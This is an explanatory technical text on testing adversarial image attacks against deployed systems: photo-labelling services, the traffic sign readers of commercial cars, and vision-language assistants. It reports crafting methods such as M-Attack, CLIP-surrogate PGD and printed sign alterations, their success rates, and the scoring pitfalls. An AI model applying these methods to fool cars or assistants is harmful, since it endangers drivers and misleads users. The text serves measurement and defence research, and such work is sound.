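Renaming a label can produce the same figures as a worse model. Suppose 40 of the 400 photographs show beaches, and the vendor renames "beach" to "coast". With the old label mapping, all 40 count as errors in all three versions. If the attack and the noise previously caused errors equally often on beaches and on everything else, the error rates are again 10%, 17% and 37%.

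Every new clean error falls in one class, which points to a changed label. The tester adds "coast" to the mapping and rescores the saved responses, and the rates return to 0%, 8% and 30%. Google made a real change of this kind in February 2020, when it replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". Adding "person" to both mappings would remove the false errors, but the tester could no longer tell whether an attack had made the service mistake a man for a woman.

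If an attack counts as a success whenever the top label changes, the tester has to compare the service's top label for each adversarial image with its top label for the clean image on the same date. Using last year's label for the clean image would count every label renamed since then as a success.

A small change in the attack's success rate calls for a paired comparison. Suppose the attack worked on 120 photographs before the service changed and on 112 afterward, because it stopped working on 20 and started working on 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A fall from 120 to 56, with 70 photographs lost and 6 gained, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

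Even a clear fall in attack success applies only to the old images. An attacker can craft new ones with a better method, such as OPS, which transfers well even to a ViT. The tester should therefore also send a newly crafted set at the later date, and measure that set's zoo transfer rate before calculating a new deployment gap.

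## Testing whole systems in vehicles

A traffic sign recognition system combines a car's camera, software that decides what to show the driver, and an *object detector*, a network that finds and labels objects within a picture. A labelling service gives one answer for each photograph, but the car's camera records many frames of a road sign as the car approaches. An attack can fool the detector in most frames and still leave the correct sign on the dashboard.

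### Printed signs on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the sign reader of a production car without access to its model. They trained surrogates on about 11,400 pictures of German speed limit signs, then altered signs so that a surrogate read a different speed. They designed the alterations to work on average over random changes in angle, size and brightness, to help them survive printing and filming. They also kept the alterations grey so that people might mistake them for wear.

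They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool the car, and full-size signs are expensive to print, so they screened the designs first:

1. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen and photographed them from different angles, 7 to 15 metres away.
2. They ran the photographs through a network that they had not used to craft the signs.
3. They applied a clean filter and kept about 100 signs that this network misread in more than 90% of the remaining views.
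4. They chose a final set by hand and printed it at full size.

The car then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers recorded the sign reader's output. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and did so on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had passed the screening. If the researchers printed 40 signs, 16 would have succeeded, or about 1% of the 1,500 designs, although some of the unprinted designs might also have worked.

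The scoring rule matters here too. Morgulis and colleagues counted a success when the car read the attacker's chosen speed, or when the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted a failure if the car showed nothing, although that would be a success for an attacker who wants to hide a sign.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

The largest test of commercial cars used hiding attacks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; published 2025) tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, labeled C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

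The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failure on the cars.

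For the main test, the researchers crafted each of three attacks on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried them against five car functions, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in bright sunlight. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

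The table gives the number of successful runs out of six, three for each surrogate:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RP2 crafted on Faster R-CNN and SIB crafted on YOLO v5 hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published transfer rate and had worked on a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

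Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But no combination gave mixed results, which suggests that the outcome depends mostly on the sign and the car rather than on chance. If so, the 30 combinations are a better measure of sample size than the 90 runs. Even if the combinations were independent, two successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

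Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they count all the sales of five brands but tested one model from each of four.

### How a car remembers a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers stopped each car in front of a real sign for one or three seconds. They hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. On every run, C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

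The system stores a sign and its position until the car has passed that position, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call *spatial memorization*. A hiding attack must work throughout the approach, because a single clear view can put the sign into memory. A *spoofing attack*, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there, may need to work only briefly.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. None of the six altered stop signs fooled C1, even though it did not remember signs, and the only car that the attacks did fool, C2, remembered them. If a stop sign that appeared only briefly on the display counted as a failed attack, the scoring rule may have had the same effect on C1 as memory. The researchers describe memory as one potential major factor and leave the other causes open.

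### From frames to a system rate

Published success rates for sign attacks are usually averages over video frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues derived a way to estimate success against a system with memory from these averages.

Let $d$ be the distance from which the detector can read an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time the system needs to memorize a sign. The car travels $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains

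$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

windows in which the system could memorize the sign. If the attack succeeds in window $j$ with probability $f_j$, and the windows are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is the product of the $f_j$. A spoofing attack fails only if it fails in every window, so its chance of success is 1 minus the product of the $(1-f_j)$.

Researchers usually measure success over fixed stretches of road, such as 5 metres. With $n$ equal stretches, each contains $m/n$ windows, which gives the two system-level rates:

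$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack, the paper's name for spoofing. Hiding a sign requires success in every window, while spoofing one requires success in only one window, so for the same $f_i$ the spoofing rate is never lower than the hiding rate. If an attack works half the time in each of five windows, it hides a sign on 3% of approaches but spoofs one on 97%.

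Take a car that approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second and can read it from 30 metres. The camera records 20 frames per second, and the system needs half a second to memorize a sign. That gives six windows of 5 metres, with ten frames in each:

| Distance to the sign | 30–25 m | 25–20 m | 20–15 m | 15–10 m | 10–5 m | 5–0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the attack hides the sign | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 10 |

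The attack hides the sign in 50 of the 60 frames, a per-frame rate of 83%. But the system rate is only

$$1\times1\times0.9\times0.9\times0.2\times1\approx0.16$$

because the car gets a good view of the sign between 10 and 5 metres. A spoofing attack with the opposite pattern, successful in only the other ten frames, would have a per-frame rate of 17% and a system rate of 84%.

These results depend heavily on $t$, which outsiders don't know. The parking test showed only that one second is enough. In the example, the hiding rate rises to 40% if $t$ is one second and falls to about 0.01% if $t$ is a tenth of a second. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore average over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

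Speed matters for the same reason. At 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the camera has much longer to read the sign, so the example's hiding rate would fall from 16% to about 0.03%. At normal road speeds, the same signs may therefore work more than 6.67% of the time.

Independence is also a strong assumption, since the same printed pattern appears in every window. An attack with an 83% chance of success in each of six windows has a 33% chance of succeeding in all six if the windows are independent, but an 83% chance if they are fully correlated. The formula is a rough guide and can't replace a test on a car.

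### How earlier attacks rank

Wang, Xie and colleagues then printed stop sign attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres. They tested each attack on the detector used to craft it and on six other public detectors:

| Attack | Own detector, per frame | Own detector, system | Other detectors, per frame | Other detectors, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
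| SIB, hiding | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, spoofing | 29.1% | 87.6% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The new measure greatly lowers the hiding rates but doesn't change the order of the three attacks in either setting. On the other detectors, RP2 comes first and FTE last, the reverse of the order in the original papers. The reversal already appears in the per-frame rates, so it comes from testing all three attacks under the same conditions, not from the new measure.

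Per frame, SIB seems better at hiding signs than at spoofing them, but the estimated system rates show the opposite. Some per-frame improvements also add little at the system level. Nested patterns, with one part designed for long distances and another for short ones, raised RP2's per-frame spoofing rate from 67.6% to 82.8%. The system rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked at some point on almost every approach to the sign.

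The RP2 and FTE attacks have higher system-level success rates on other detectors than on the ones they were designed against. RP2's original target still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a hiding attack fails if it is weak over even one stretch of the vehicle's approach.

The table also allows a better comparison with the cars than the 51.6% figure, which came from papers with different surrogates, targets and distances. On the six public detectors, the hiding attacks averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% at system level. On the cars, the stop sign attacks worked in 2 of 12 combinations, or 17%. Most of the apparent deployment gap for stop signs may therefore come from comparing per-frame rates with results over a car's whole approach to the sign. The similarity between 12.6% and 17% could also be a coincidence, because 12 combinations are very few and the 12.6%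 assumes much faster driving. None of the 18 speed limit combinations worked on the cars, and there is no similar system-level estimate to compare them with.

### Newer tests on cars

The 2024 vehicle tests covered only hiding. The evidence that spoofing is easier came from public detectors and from the memory test, which used real signs. Lead author Ningfei Wang said in a UC Irvine statement (2025) that memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected", but the study had not spoofed one on a commercial car.

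Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested spoofing in vehicles in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make posters that a detector classifies as traffic signs, with YOLO v5 as the surrogate. They then drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after every run to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign on 97% of runs.

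This result supports the prediction that spoofing succeeds far more often than hiding, but the comparison is imperfect. The attack was newer, the cars may have been different, and nobody tested a hiding attack on them. The two teams also share members, including Wang. Some of the success may come from posters that look like signs, since 21% of participants in a user study thought the attack images showed a real sign. Driving past harmless posters of the same size and style would provide the equivalent of a noise baseline.

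No other team seems to have repeated the hiding test on commercial cars. Recent papers still report results per photograph. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a defence by attaching RP2 stickers to a real speed limit sign and photographing it from four distances, all under 5 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for the defended versions. These counts don't measure what a car would display after a full approach to the sign.

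The formulas above don't cover attacks that make a system read one sign as another, as the printed signs of Morgulis and colleagues did. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the driver sees the reading from the last window before the car passes a speed limit sign, and otherwise the reading from the first window.

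A brief false detection may be enough to put a sign on a car's dashboard but not to stop the car. Ma and colleagues simulated a self-driving car approaching false stop signs, with ten runs per attack. Their own attack made the car stop every time, while three earlier spoofing attacks, including SIB, never did. The detector recognized SIB's false sign only at short range, which left too little time to affect the car's decision. Hiding attacks can also fail to affect the driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which a detector missed more than 70% of the objects under attack, with no effect on the complete driving system.

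### What carries over to still images

The 6.67% figure can't be used to estimate the success rate against a photo-labelling service. The cars' cameras filmed printed patterns outdoors, while a service receives the attacker's image file directly, usually altered within a perturbation budget. A service that classifies each upload separately also has no earlier frames from an approach to use, so neither formula applies to a single photograph.

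The formulas become relevant when a product combines answers from several pictures. Suppose the holiday-photo service tags an album "dog" if at least one photograph in it receives that label, and an album contains six photographs of a dog. An attack that removes the label from 30% of single photographs would remove the tag from only

$$0.3^6\approx0.07\%$$

of such albums if the results are independent, or from 30% if they are fully correlated. Adding a false tag is easier. An attack that produces the label "dog" on only 5% of photographs without dogs would still add the tag to 26% of six-photograph albums, again assuming independence.

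The tester should upload whole albums and score both the tag that customers see and the labels for each photograph. The tester should also decide in advance how to count an error message or an empty response, because either could be a success for an attacker who wants to hide something and a failure for one who wants a particular false label.

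## Vision-language assistants as targets

The holiday-photo service could replace its labels with captions written by a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Some papers report that transfer attacks succeed against these assistants more than 90% of the time. Most of these attacks use surrogates that are not ImageNet classifiers, so their success does not show that transfer rates on public ImageNet models predict attack success against assistants.

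### From pixels to an answer

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe how most current systems process a picture:

1. A *vision encoder* turns the picture into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what it shows. Many encoders produce one embedding for each small patch and another that summarizes the whole picture.
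2. A connecting network converts the embeddings into a form that the language model can use.
3. The language model combines them with the user's question and writes an answer.

Many vision-language assistants use CLIP as the encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It has no fixed list of classes. Several versions are public, so an attacker can use them as surrogates for an assistant whose encoder is secret.

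In a targeted attack, the attacker alters a picture $x$ until its embedding resembles that of a target $t$, which can be another picture or a phrase. With $K$ public encoders $f_1,\dots,f_K$, the attacker looks for

$$x^{adv}=\arg\max_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_k(x'),f_k(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The cosine similarity $\cos(a,b)=a\cdot b/(\|a\|\,\|b\|)$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When $t$ is a phrase, CLIP's text network computes its embedding. PGD can solve this problem with the same small steps it uses against a classifier.

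Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the original picture at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). An attack that moves the picture to (0.6, 0.8) raises its similarity to the target from 0 to 0.8, but its similarity to the original is still 0.6. The assistant might then describe the target, the original or a mixture of both.

An untargeted attack only moves the embedding away from where it started, by maximizing

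$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f_k(x')-f_k(x)\|_2^2$$

Neither formula contains an ImageNet label or a class boundary, and papers that use them usually report no success rate on a second ImageNet classifier. Without that rate, there is no $Z$ from which to calculate a deployment gap. This is easy to overlook because the test photographs often come from the same ImageNet-compatible set as in zoo experiments.

### Early results on Bard and other assistants

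Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, ran the untargeted attack on 100 of these photographs with a budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were a vision transformer, CLIP and the encoder of BLIP-2, an open vision-language model. They counted an attack as successful only when the assistant got the main object wrong, so mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects did not count.

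| Assistant | Wrong on unaltered photographs | Wrong on altered photographs | Refused altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

The assistants made few errors on unaltered photographs, so their ordinary mistakes explain very little of these results. Refusals affect the measured rates more. Bing Chat rejected 30% of the altered pictures because it detected noise in them, and counting those rejections as successes would raise the attack success rate against it from 26% to 56%.

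Dong and colleagues also altered images to try to make three complete open vision-language models produce a chosen sentence. These images misled Bard 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the embedding attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do.

The Bard tests took place in September 2023 and the GPT-4V test in October. Vendors have since replaced all four systems, so the figures are of historical interest.

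### The 2025 results above 90%

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher success rates with M-Attack, a targeted attack that uses three versions of CLIP. At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop of the picture being altered, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture or a crop of the target.

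Cropping made a large difference. Matching whole images without cropping gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the assistants. I-FGSM similarly fools its own surrogate but transfers poorly.

Li and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For the main success rate, the assistant described both the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The second method used keywords that the researchers had written for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o matched these with the descriptions, and the researchers checked 20% of its work by hand. The results for 100 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, were:

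| Assistant | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |

The headline success rate of over 90% applies only to the three OpenAI models and depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the success rate was 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, it was 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.5.

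Neither scoring method checks whether the assistant still recognized the original picture. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a pug to resemble a child eating cake, and the assistant answers "a pug sitting beside a birthday cake". The looser keyword rule counts this as a success because one keyword matches, but the rule used for Bard would count it as a failure. The similarity score might also count it as a success, because the judge is instructed not to lower the score much for extra information in one description.

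A failed targeted attack can still disrupt an assistant. When AnyAttack, an earlier method, failed on Gemini 2.0, 76% of the answers were vague and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". An untargeted test would probably count many of those answers as errors.

### Six production models in 2026

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on a group of CLIP models for 15,000 steps, adding small random transformations. The budget was 8/255 in most tests. In their two main tests of misrecognition, success ranged from 22% to 100% across six production models. They note that attacks meant to change an assistant's behaviour transfer less reliably than attacks on what it recognizes.

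The first test used photographs of eight well-documented historical events, altered to match the phrase "fake news". The researchers asked each model five times whether the event was real, and another language model classified the answers. The second test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered separately to resemble each of the other nine, giving 90 images. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the second test excluded them.

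| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

The Gemini row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in the first test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second.

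The first column is weak evidence of each model's general vulnerability. Each rate comes from 40 answers about only eight photographs, and asking again about the same photograph adds little information about others. Repeated attempts do help an attacker, though, since seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once in five attempts.

It is also unclear whether the attack made the models interpret the pictures as "fake news" or only made the pictures look edited. In one published answer, ChatGPT called a photograph fake because it "appears altered / synthetic", which was true of the file it received. In another demonstration, several assistants identified which of two pictures had been manipulated by the visible noise in it. Altering the same photographs to match an unrelated phrase would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of phrase.

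The identity test gives better evidence of targeted transfer, because noise alone is unlikely to make a model name a specific wrong person. The last column is harder to interpret because it counts any answer that doesn't name the real person, including "I don't know". Readers would need error rates on unaltered and noisy photographs for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues describe several failures:

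- At 4/255, hardly any of the altered faces made a model name the chosen person.
- Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article fooled none of the models, probably because they could read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the question drew attention to the text.
- Pictures of medicine packaging needed a budget of 32/255.
- Long answers sometimes named the target object, which could alert a user.

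### Tests of newer models

M-Attack, the first attack to pass 90%, works much less well on some successors to the GPT and Claude models in these tests. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that it succeeds 40% of the time on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from many crops at each step and adds pictures similar to the target. It succeeds 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

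In 2025, M-Attack succeeded far more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. In the newer results, attacks succeeded more often on Anthropic's models. The change could come from the models, image processing before the encoder, or differences between the two experiments. Whatever the cause, a vendor's result from one year poorly predicts attack success on its next model.

Stricter scoring gives much lower rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) introduces PRAF-Attack and compares it with M-Attack at a similarity threshold of 0.8:

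| Assistant | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 called real events fake 67.5% of the time in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but M-Attack made its description closely match the target's (a score above 0.8) only 2.1% of the time. Both the attacks and the tasks differ. One wrong word is enough for a false verdict, while a score above 0.8 requires a closely matching description.

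### How much comes from lenient scoring

Li and colleagues repeated their test with 1,000 photographs and several thresholds, so it is possible to see how much the choice matters:

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

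The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and require the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher. On GPT-4o, about a quarter of the photographs scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so they counted as successes only at the lower threshold. The 23.4% success rate at a threshold of 0.8 is close to the 22.4% in the later paper, so the measurement seems repeatable.

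Lenient scoring cannot fully explain M-Attack's result. AttackVLM, an older attack that matches whole pictures using a single surrogate, succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-4o with the same judge, threshold and budget. Its perturbations were also slightly larger on average. This suggests that unrelated pictures rarely pass the threshold by accident, so M-Attack must have changed how GPT-4o interpreted the image in most cases.

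### Similar encoders and similar training data

The rates may also be high because the assistants' encoders resemble CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks shopping agents, includes a small test of this explanation. Its attack succeeded on 82% of attempts against a CLIP encoder, 52% against the related EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. Similarity to CLIP therefore seems to help considerably, but the attack still works fairly often on the other encoders. The paper calls these results indicative rather than definitive.

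Results on assistants also suggest that the vision encoder matters more than the language model. M-Attack succeeded about as often against reasoning models as against their ordinary counterparts. Its success rate was 94% on o1 and 95% on GPT-4o, and 35% and 37% on the two versions of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the models in each pair share vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text.

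The best surrogate differs between assistants. Removing one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, from M-Attack's surrogates lowered its success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Removing the version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, lowered success on GPT-4o to 66%. These differences could reflect how closely each surrogate matches each assistant's hidden encoder. But the surrogates differ in size, training data and patch size, so the experiment doesn't show which similarity matters.

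Shared training data is the hardest explanation to test, because the vendors don't disclose their data. Overlap between LAION and OpenAI's training data could explain why the LAION surrogate helped so much on GPT-4o, but so could the surrogate's smaller patches. A controlled test would train two encoders of the same design on different web pictures and compare how well attacks crafted on each transfer.

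Neither kind of similarity is enough without a suitable attack. AttackVLM used the same three versions of CLIP one at a time, and none gave more than 2% success on GPT-4o. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, two open vision-language models gave 13% and 16% success on GPT-4o when used separately, but 41% when used together. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%.

The perturbation may also contain a faint picture of the target. Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to match a phrase about a public figure smoking. The result showed a recognizable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. If the perturbations in ordinary tests also contain such shapes, they could work on many encoders because the encoders detect those shapes. This could be tested by overlaying a faint copy of the target picture, within the same perturbation budget, and comparing its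 success rate with the attack's.

### Attacks crafted on an ImageNet classifier

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is the closest available test of transfer rates on public ImageNet models. Liang et al. crafted untargeted adversarial images on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then tested them on other ImageNet models and three vision-language assistants. Their attack, PIA, distorts the picture at each step as if the camera had moved. PIA-Mix alternates PIA with SID, an earlier attack that rescales the picture.

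They used 1,000 photographs for the ImageNet models and a random 100 of them for the assistants, which they questioned in two ways. The closed question was whether the picture showed the true class, and "no" counted as a success. The open question asked for the main object, and Claude 3.5 judged whether the answer matched the true label or a synonym. In the table, the zoo average excludes ResNet-50 itself, and each assistant has the closed rate followed by the open one:

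| Attack | Zoo average | Qwen2-VL | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (shuffles and transforms blocks) | 72.6% | 83% / 70% | 49% / 68% | 40% / 54% |
| SID | 79.7% | 85% / 72% | 54% / 72% | 39% / 54% |
| PIA | 80.5% | 87% / 73% | 56% / 76% | 43% / 58% |
| PIA-Mix | 83.5% | 89% / 79% | 59% / 79% | 50% / 67% |
| PIA-Mix with DI and TI | 86.1% | 91% / 81% | 61% / 82% | 57% / 75% |

Adversarial images crafted on an ImageNet classifier can therefore mislead assistants, at least when any wrong answer counts as success. PIA-Mix's approximate deployment gap on GPT-4o is 33.5 points with the closed question and 16.5 with the open one. On Qwen2-VL, the gaps are −5.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. Because the gap depends on the assistant and the question, the zoo average alone cannot predict these success rates.

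The ranking carried over much better. Across the ten attacks in the paper, the rank correlation between the zoo average and the average open rate is about 0.92, calculated here from the published results. But the ten are five attacks, each tested with and without DI and TI, two older additions that resize or shift the picture. It is unclear whether a zoo ranking would hold for a more varied set of attacks.

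Liang and colleagues do not report the assistants' error rates on unaltered photographs. This matters most for the open question, where the judge may count an error if an assistant correctly calls a pug a "dog", because the true label is narrower. Such judgments could be one reason Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o made more errors on the open question than on the closed one. Another could be that the closed question names the right answer, which may encourage the assistant to agree.

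These rates also cannot show whether ResNet-50 or CLIP is the better surrogate, because the attacks had different goals. PIA-Mix made Claude 3.5 miss the main object 79% of the time, and M-Attack made it describe the target, which is much harder, 29% of the time. A fair comparison would use the same goal, photographs, budget and scoring rule for both surrogates.

### Testing a service that writes captions

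Suppose the holiday-photo service now writes captions, and the same 400 photographs pass a new clean filter. The tester submits two sets of untargeted adversarial images, one crafted on ResNet-50 and the other on CLIP, both with a budget of 16/255. A language model judges whether each caption gets the main subject wrong.

The judge will also make mistakes, so the tester should read a sample of captions without knowing its verdicts. If the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of correct captions and misses a share $b$ of wrong ones, the rate it reports for a true error rate $r$ is

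$$o=r(1-b)+(1-r)a \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{o-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of correct captions ($a$) and misses 5% of incorrect ones ($b$). If it reports errors on 30% of the ResNet-50 images and 60% of the CLIP images, the corrected rates are about 24% and 59%. Wrongly flagged captions inflate the lower rate more because a weak attack leaves more correct captions to flag.

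The ResNet-50 images fooled the zoo target 80% of the time, so their deployment gap is about 56 points. The tester should report the 59% separately, as evidence of what an attacker with public CLIP models could do. Subtracting it from 80% would compare attacks crafted on different surrogates, so the difference would not measure how well the zoo rate predicts success on the service.
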